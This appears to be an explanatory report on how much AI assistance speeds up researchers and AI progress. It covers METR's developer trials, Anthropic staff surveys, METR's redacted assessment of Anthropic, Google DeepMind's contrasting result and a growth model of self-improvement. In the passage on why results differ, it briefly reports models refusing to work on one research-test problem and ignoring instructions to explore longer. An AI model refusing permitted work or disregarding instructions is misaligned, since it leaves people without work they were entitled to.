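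In November Epoch AI again reported on six models, this time including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, Epoch AI drops tasks once models can do them, as it did with a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right. The remaining tasks are ones that AI still fails, so models can score low on them even if AI already automates a good deal of work.

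### Why the results differ so much

The age of the models explains only part of the difference. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, came close to the best experts on TasteVal. Fable 5.1 scored even higher on TasteVal but failed every task at Epoch AI in October. In tests held within a few months of each other, the same model can be as good as an expert at one kind of research and unacceptable at another.

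A clear score makes up for weak judgment. An agent with ten mediocre ideas can try them all, keep the best and build on it, without knowing in advance which is promising. This works well when each attempt takes minutes and little compute, as in the training-code test. Without a score, the agent has to decide whether a failed experiment means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and which result is worth reporting. GPT-6 Astra's output limit and the two rejected papers are failures of this kind. Fable 5.1's tendency not to repeat experiments would do much more harm without a reliable score to correct it.

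Kirgis and colleagues could not agree whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or simply became stuck on an early conclusion. If the agents mostly stop too soon and misjudge their budgets, better instructions or training might fix the problem quickly. Two thirds of the collaborators thought beforehand that flaws in the software around the model might explain a failure. But agents ignored explicit instructions to explore for longer, and when the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve that software, its changes did not address the underlying problems. These results make a quick fix through instructions less likely, though they don't show much about what further training could do.

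Outside tests may also understate what developers can do with their own models. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of TasteVal's eight problems. Kirgis and colleagues could not run their full test on Fable 5 because the public version is deliberately limited on frontier AI research. A developer's own staff may have a version without those limits, and outsiders cannot check how much better it would do.

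## How much faster do researchers and programmers work with AI?

Estimates of how AI affects the speed of skilled technical staff range from tasks taking 19 per cent longer to a twelvefold speed-up. The lowest come from experiments that timed open-source programmers, and the highest from staff at an AI company who judged their own work. The experiments used older models and left out many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. The staff estimates probably include extra work of little value, and depend on people's unreliable sense of how much time they saved. Two researchers have tried to correct for such problems at Anthropic, and their guesses for the speed-up in spring 2026 were about 1.55 and 2.5 times.

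### The 2025 trial

In an early experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, finished 56 per cent faster. But Becker, Rush and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that the task was very basic and that the model had probably learned from a lot of similar code. Studies of real work had found gains of 14 to 51 per cent in measures such as lines of code, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

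Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial on real work and measured how long it took. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

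When AI was allowed, the developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including any changes that a reviewer requested. The main result was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

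Over 246 tasks, AI increased the time the developers took by 19 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. On a task that takes an hour without AI, this is like believing you took 48 minutes when you took 71. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger savings, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

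The screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They also produced 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a study that counted lines would have recorded a large gain from the same work.

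Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complicated, the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them, AI's output was unreliable, and the developers were too optimistic about its usefulness. The 44 per cent of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against the common objection that the developers were slower because they lacked practice.

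The trial is a poor guide to programmers in general because it studied only sixteen people, working on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might still speed people up a lot on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools tested are also well out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about today's models. The trial's finding about perception is more likely to still hold, because a better model does not obviously make people better at guessing how long they would have taken without it.

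### The follow-up in which many refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
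| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Cutting the time by 18 per cent makes someone about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

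Suppose this developer had one such task and eight two-hour tasks on which AI made no difference. All nine would take him 36 hours without AI and 18 hours with it, so AI would double his speed. If he left out the long task, the trial would show no speedup.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people, although it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason. The work had also become harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one.

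In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for larger effects in the same data. The overall speed-up was 6 per cent, and the developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25 per cent. On tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the speed-up was 12 per cent, which is some evidence that they could tell which tasks AI would help with. However, the data don't include tasks that developers never submitted, and no reanalysis can correct for that.

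Developers may refuse to work without AI even if it doesn't save them time. In the 2025 trial, some developers found that work took less effort with AI, and many kept using Cursor, though AI had slowed them down on average. METR still thought, partly because of its conversations with participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign of "material acceleration". That is likely, given how much the models had improved, but the new data are very weak evidence for the size of the effect.

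METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade people to give up AI for a while. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would prevent developers from keeping particular tasks out of the study, but even fewer might agree to take part.

### What staff estimate

Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The company still thought it plausible that many of its technical staff were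 doing their core work several times faster. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. He may have meant the company's overall progress, which would explain much of the difference.

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this figure came from informal polls where people voted with emoji reactions, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. The March figure was a median for output rather than an average for speed, and a few very high votes can pull up an average, so the two figures do not show that the gain tripled between March and October. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's models had improved only about twofold.

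In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, carried out between February and April 2026, answers varied with the wording of the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

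Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded to this survey, and those who did may have had unusual experiences with AI. The employees who gave low answers may also have overcorrected.

Staff surveys can make AI look less capable too, depending on what the answers are for. In a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems:

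- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was 40 per cent and someone who thought it was zero had to give the same answer.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
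- Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers, which could have put pressure on them to lower their estimates, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
- One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. It also objected that ruling out full automation would not rule out AI dramatically speeding up AI research while people still chose the direction of that research.

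### Why people's estimates run high

Another METR study (2026) shows how a large time saving on individual tasks can shrink to a much smaller gain overall. METR analysed 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each record. METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent, which it estimated from when they typed messages. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another.

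METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain, partly because people use AI where they expect it to help. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with AI, at four times her normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same eight-hour day of work would have taken her 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so she is 2.5 times as fast overall. If she thinks only of the coding when someone asks about her productivity, she will say she is four times as fast.

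Some of that coding may also be low-value work that she would not have done without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In a small sample of one employee's work, such tasks made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. If the same share of our researcher's coding were extra work with no value, her useful output would be only about 1.6 times what it was before. Most extra work has some value, so the real figure would be between 1.6 and 2.5.

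Anthropic's March poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway. But respondents may still have thought about all the tasks they now do, including the extra ones, and METR suspects this often happens in Anthropic's surveys.

People also have to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. The developers in the 2025 trial got this wrong even though they had just done similar tasks both ways. Someone who has hardly written code by hand for months has even less to compare with. The time spent on review is also easy to leave out, especially when a colleague does it. If an agent writes a change in ten minutes and another engineer spends an hour checking it, the person who requested the change may remember only the ten minutes.

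However, trials that time one task at a time can miss the benefit of working on several at once. The METR employee with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others mostly ran about one. Running more agents may also just produce more low-value work, and METR could not tell from seven people which effect was larger.

### What would a true fourfold speed-up mean?

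In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would follow if Anthropic's March figure were literally true. He defines a fourfold speed-up by comparing two companies. In one, staff have their current AI tools. In the other, they have no AI, but every technical employee does four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without getting tired. The speed-up is fourfold if Anthropic would consider the two equally productive.

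Greenblatt estimates the effect on research with

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45,

where each term is a multiple of its level without AI. If labour becomes four times as fast and experiment compute stays the same, research becomes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which do not speed up. The progress multiplier is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. He is unsure about the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would give a multiplier between about 1.3 and 2.1.

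On Greenblatt's main assumptions, progress would double once labour became 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would need a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain it observed. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate. His formula gives a more than fivefold increase in progress if labour becomes 40 times as fast, though he trusts it only for changes smaller than thirtyfold.

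Greenblatt considered a real fourfold speed-up very unlikely. He guessed that the true figure was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his formula, a speed-up of 1.55 times would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A fourfold speed-up would have put Anthropic close to doubling its rate of progress in spring 2026. It would also have led Greenblatt to expect fully automated coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, mostly because it would mean that AI was already more capable than he had thought.

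Greenblatt also objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. A respondent who answered "four times" might have meant that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim than being four times as productive, because without AI she would have skipped some of those tasks for more valuable work. His criticism of the poll is stronger than the evidence for his own number, which he offered with low confidence.

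In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, derived a higher estimate from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output grows with the square root of the code they produce when their other work stays the same. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive.

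This result hardly changes if other work is harder to replace with code than the formula assumes. In that case, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have sped up their coding by more than eight times for them to produce the same amount of code. The extra time for other work would keep their overall gain at about 2.75.

Kwa's estimate depends much more on how useful the new code is. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the new code also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing (a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial), the gain falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and METR noted that others on its staff disagreed. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers now divide their time and how many lines its AI-written code needs to do the same thing.

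## Has AI assistance sped up progress at the leading companies?

AI assistance has probably sped up progress at Anthropic. METR's best guesses imply that the company's models were improving about 1.7 times as fast in October 2026 as they would have without AI, although its findings are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.1. But METR could publish only part of its evidence, and critics have proposed explanations that attribute less of the progress to AI. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in the same month. OpenAI has mostly published figures on how its researchers use AI, which don't measure how fast its models improve.

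### What METR measured at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company's models had begun to improve faster, and how much of any change was due to AI. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which the team used mostly to analyse the data.

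Anthropic's main public measure was AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI puts about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, according to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. AECI is more useful for comparing Claude models with each other, including those Anthropic never released.

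METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as the others by using the date on which most Anthropic employees got access to them. Brinsa notes that METR relied on Anthropic's records of these models' scores and did not ask to test them itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out an explanation that the public models alone had left open, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump after which the old rate of progress resumed. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

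The calculation behind such figures is simple. Anthropic's method fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then compares how steep they are:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it.

If a company's best score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 28.5, the ratio is 1.9. METR compared the year after October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It got several answers, depending on the analysis:

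| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for how the index spreads out the difficulty of tasks. No one can observe difficulty directly, so the index has to rely on assumptions about it. When a new model solves a few tasks that no earlier model could solve, it gains more points the harder those tasks are assumed to be. METR tried other assumptions about the spread, and most fitted the data about equally well. The results ranged from Anthropic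 barely accelerating to nearly tripling its pace.

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

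Most of the METR team, but not all, settled on a doubling. They limited the conclusion to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. An Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists this restriction among METR's reasons for thinking it might be overstating the acceleration, since progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The restriction is a serious limit because models that reach the expert level on scored research tasks can still fail at choosing what to investigate. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the company's benchmarks, which leaves fewer tasks that are useful for comparing the newest models.

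### Was it more compute?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's steeper line. It had seen the company's training compute figures, including how much went into each kind of training.

Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the older, flatter line. If compute keeps multiplying by the same factor every year, it should keep adding about the same number of points each year. Compute could therefore explain the steeper line only if its growth rate had risen. METR could check the growth rate directly, so this conclusion needed much less judgment than the rest of the assessment, although outsiders can't repeat the check.

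But companies also use compute for experiments, which a limit on the size of training runs doesn't restrict. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a forum post from late November, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Some of the faster progress would then come from the additional experiments. Tadepalli calculates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

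Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute one of 0.45. For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast with no extra experiment compute, labour would have to become about 5.3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute grow together, each needs to grow only 2.5 times, and labour accounts for about 55 per cent of the gain. Subtracting a fifth of labour's share for hiring and other causes unrelated to AI leaves 44 per cent of the gain attributable to AI.

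This is a good objection to treating METR's 80 per cent as settled, but it has two weaknesses. First, experiment compute, like training compute, could only make progress accelerate if it began to grow faster than before, and Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that it did. Second, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the extra experiments. At least some of them should then count as AI's contribution when estimating how Anthropic would have fared without AI. It makes sense to count them separately when estimating the effect of a regulatory cap on experiment compute, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules of that kind.

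### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration it saw in October 2026. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause.

The interview evidence that became public is mixed. According to Brinsa's summary, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because writing the code took too long, but that they tried many more with AI. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" that this might soon change. The speed-up therefore came mostly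 from people working faster with AI.

The 80 per cent applies to October 2026, not to the whole year that METR measured. METR thought that causes other than AI had a large effect in late 2025, when the line first became steeper. Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures quotes the company as saying that it had interviewed the people responsible for the advance, and that they had made it "without significant aid" from the models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to share.

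Other figures from Anthropic also show that AI was doing far less of the work when progress first sped up than it was a year later. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that the amount of code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI R&D in February 2026 but 26 per cent in August.

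The code figures also allow a rough check on METR's conclusion. Kwa's square-root assumption and Greenblatt's formula together imply that AI made research about 1.3 times as fast at the end of 2025 and 1.8 times as fast in the second quarter of 2026. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up, so the multipliers for overall progress are lower, at about 1.2 and 1.5. These figures are too high if much of the new code was padding, and too low if AI also helped with work other than coding. They suggest that a large effect by October was plausible, but that AI is unlikely to have doubled the pace from the beginning.

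METR's two headline figures do not amount to a progress multiplier of two either. Suppose models improve at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed. Without AI, they would improve at 1.2 times the old pace, so the multiplier is

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

With the same share, an overall pace of 1.3 times gives a multiplier of about 1.2, and a pace of 3 times gives about 2.1. If the pace doubled but AI caused only 45 per cent of the increase, which is roughly Tadepalli's position, the multiplier is 1.3. All of these figures assume that the old pace would have continued without AI. If good ideas were becoming harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, so AI contributed more than these figures show.

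On Greenblatt's assumptions, a progress multiplier of 1.7 requires research to go about twice as fast, which in turn requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is much higher, at roughly 10 times. She credits AI with the whole doubling and adds that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Her figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in October, which she finds surprising. But the staff figure came from emoji votes, so the match only weakly supports hers.

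METR's finding surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding.

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where a redaction affected them. METR lists the important evidence it saw but could not describe, which according to Bot Mutiny includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers can't see how it reached that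 view.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy for new models, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

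The redacted evidence may support METR's conclusion, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Because the evidence is mixed and experts weighed it differently, it is more important for other experts to see it.

METR also disclosed problems with the process. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable, and METR never reached a conclusion on this. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also depends on companies for access, and it criticised redactions while acknowledging that it could lose access in future for doing so.

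### Anthropic's August risk report

METR could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of the acceleration. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

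The public wording was true, since the central estimate was below two, but it was misleading because a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic tied its safety commitments to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

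Anthropic's public statements became less reassuring over the year. In April, in the document that accompanied Mythos Preview, it said the acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI, and thought the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgment. After the August report, the company estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. In early November, it warned investors in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

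### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The forum writer nostalgebraist has proposed a different cause for the break. OpenAI's models improved sharply when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic got the same benefit later, and METR mistook this delayed gain from a known method for a new acceleration caused by AI.

This idea is plausible. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others in Epoch AI's comparison, so a company that switched to them late would produce a graph much like METR's, with a slope ratio of around two. The 1.4 figure also fits, because if other developers had sped up in 2024, including their models would raise the baseline and make the change after October 2025 look smaller.

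Anthropic had released a model that could reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by February 2025, eight months before METR's break. This is an obvious objection, but not a decisive one. Epoch AI points out that "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more compute while a model answers, and long written reasoning. Anthropic could have introduced the written reasoning early and expanded the training behind it later.

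Anthropic's earlier pace is harder for nostalgebraist to explain. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year and other models about 6. If Anthropic had missed the benefits of reasoning until late 2025, its models should have improved at roughly the slower rate until then. But by Anthropic's calculations, its AECI scores rose about 13.6 to 15.7 points a year before Mythos Preview, depending on the models and dates it used. That is already close to the rate for reasoning models, and METR found that the pace then nearly doubled. This is only moderate evidence because the two scales are not directly comparable, but a point on AECI would have to represent less than half as much improvement as a point on Epoch AI's index for the objection to explain the whole break.

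Public scores support the objection more than Anthropic's internal ones do. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's existing trend line in June 2026, and the frontier was still rising by about 14 points a year in November. If a company with some of the best models had doubled its pace for a year, one might expect the public frontier to rise faster too. One reason it did not is that Anthropic started below the frontier, and a developer in that position can improve twice as fast for some time before it raises the frontier. The other reason is Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR could include and Epoch AI could not.

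A delayed gain from reasoning is therefore a reasonable explanation for part of the break in late 2025, when METR also thought causes other than AI were important. It explains less of the pace a year later. For it to explain that pace, Anthropic would have had to keep finding new gains from an old method while the AI doing a growing share of its research made little difference.

### Google DeepMind's straight line

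In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It had built an index from the scores of 123 models on 92 benchmarks, and the scores of Google's best models rose in a straight line. Gemini 4 Argon was above the line. Decrypt reported that Google attributed this to more compute and greater organisational investment, not to AI assistance.

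The company's message then seemed to change. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. His statement conflicts less with the earlier one if he was using the term loosely. Google's AI could not have met Anthropic's formal definition, under which people do none of the work, because most of Google's code changes in October still needed a person. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term much more broadly in a September essay quoted by Chan and Huamani, to mean "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". In that sense, AI could have helped Google a lot while still needing people.

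It would still be odd for a major factor not to show up in the index, but the effect may have been too recent. If a company's scores had been rising by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubled, its best model three months later would be less than 4 points above the old trend. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the uncertainty about a single model can be that large. An acceleration that began at Google in the summer of 2026 would have been nearly impossible to confirm in October.

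In that case, Gemini 4 Argon could have been the start of a steeper trend. Anthropic similarly had one model well above its trend in April, and credited people rather than AI. Only its later models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Google's next models may show the same pattern, or they may return to the old trend, which would confirm its October explanation.

AI may also have been helping Google to keep improving its models at the same rate while discoveries became harder to make. Google's finding is therefore good evidence that its models had not begun to improve much faster, but weaker evidence that they would have improved just as fast without AI.

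### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI describes its own acceleration more cautiously than its figures on agent use might suggest. It reported a record number of experiments per researcher, along with growth in compute that may explain the record. Its researchers said only that AI had helped with ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These reports cannot replace an assessment like METR's. An idea that AI helped to generate might have occurred to someone a week later without AI. To estimate a progress multiplier, OpenAI would need to show that its models were improving faster than before, and then rule out other causes such as compute and hiring. Its evidence is consistent with either a small or a substantial effect.

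### Why the companies' results differ

Anthropic's and Google's results may differ partly because each company built its index from its own choice of models and benchmarks. A developer that includes many difficult programming tasks will record more progress when its models get better at programming. Different assumptions alone can also make Anthropic's acceleration look much smaller. At METR's lowest estimate, 1.1 times, the company's result would look much like Google's.

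A company that dates its models by public release may also notice an acceleration months later than one that dates them by internal use. METR counted unreleased models from the day most employees could use them. Kavukcuoglu spoke almost two months after the Argon report, which is a long time when AI's share of the work is changing as fast as it did at Anthropic between February and August.

Real differences between the companies are just as plausible. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's best internal models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic is also somewhat better at using them. It puts Google DeepMind well behind both because its models are worse at coding and at working as agents, and the company probably uses them less. The post adds that many Google DeepMind staff might be using Anthropic's models under a compute deal,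 in which case they could gain much more than the quality of their own models suggests.

That post's overall estimate is far below METR's. It estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for AI progress, which Google could easily have missed. Its ranking of the companies is a personal judgment, and newer models may have changed the order. But if the ranking is even roughly right, AI could have made a large difference at Anthropic and a difference too small to measure at Google, so both companies could have described themselves accurately in October.

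Outsiders could test these explanations by scoring every company's models, including unreleased ones, on the same benchmarks and dating each model from when staff first used it. If Google's line also bent, the disagreement came mostly from measurement. If it stayed straight while Anthropic's remained steep, differences in the models or in how staff use them would explain the disagreement better.

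## Under what conditions would the feedback loop speed itself up?

The feedback loop speeds itself up only if each improvement in AI helps research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. A company's models can improve faster for a year or two without meeting this condition, because a one-time increase in AI help raises the pace once, and the effect can then fade. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic could be a temporary effect of this kind or the start of a lasting acceleration. Economists have a simple model for telling the two apart.

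### The growth law

The economist Chad Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine. For AI software, it is

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β).

- *A* is the level of software. When it doubles, developers can get the same performance from half the compute, or run twice as many copies of an equally good model on the same chips.
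- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to more effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software grow twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it grow only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
- *β* (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make software grow half as fast once its level has doubled.
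- *θ* (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that long-run growth depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β. This ratio is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort (*R*) doubles. So far, companies have raised *R* mainly by hiring people and buying compute.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's compute stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the growth law gives

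growth rate of A = θ′ · A^λ · A^(−β) = θ′ · A^(λ−β),

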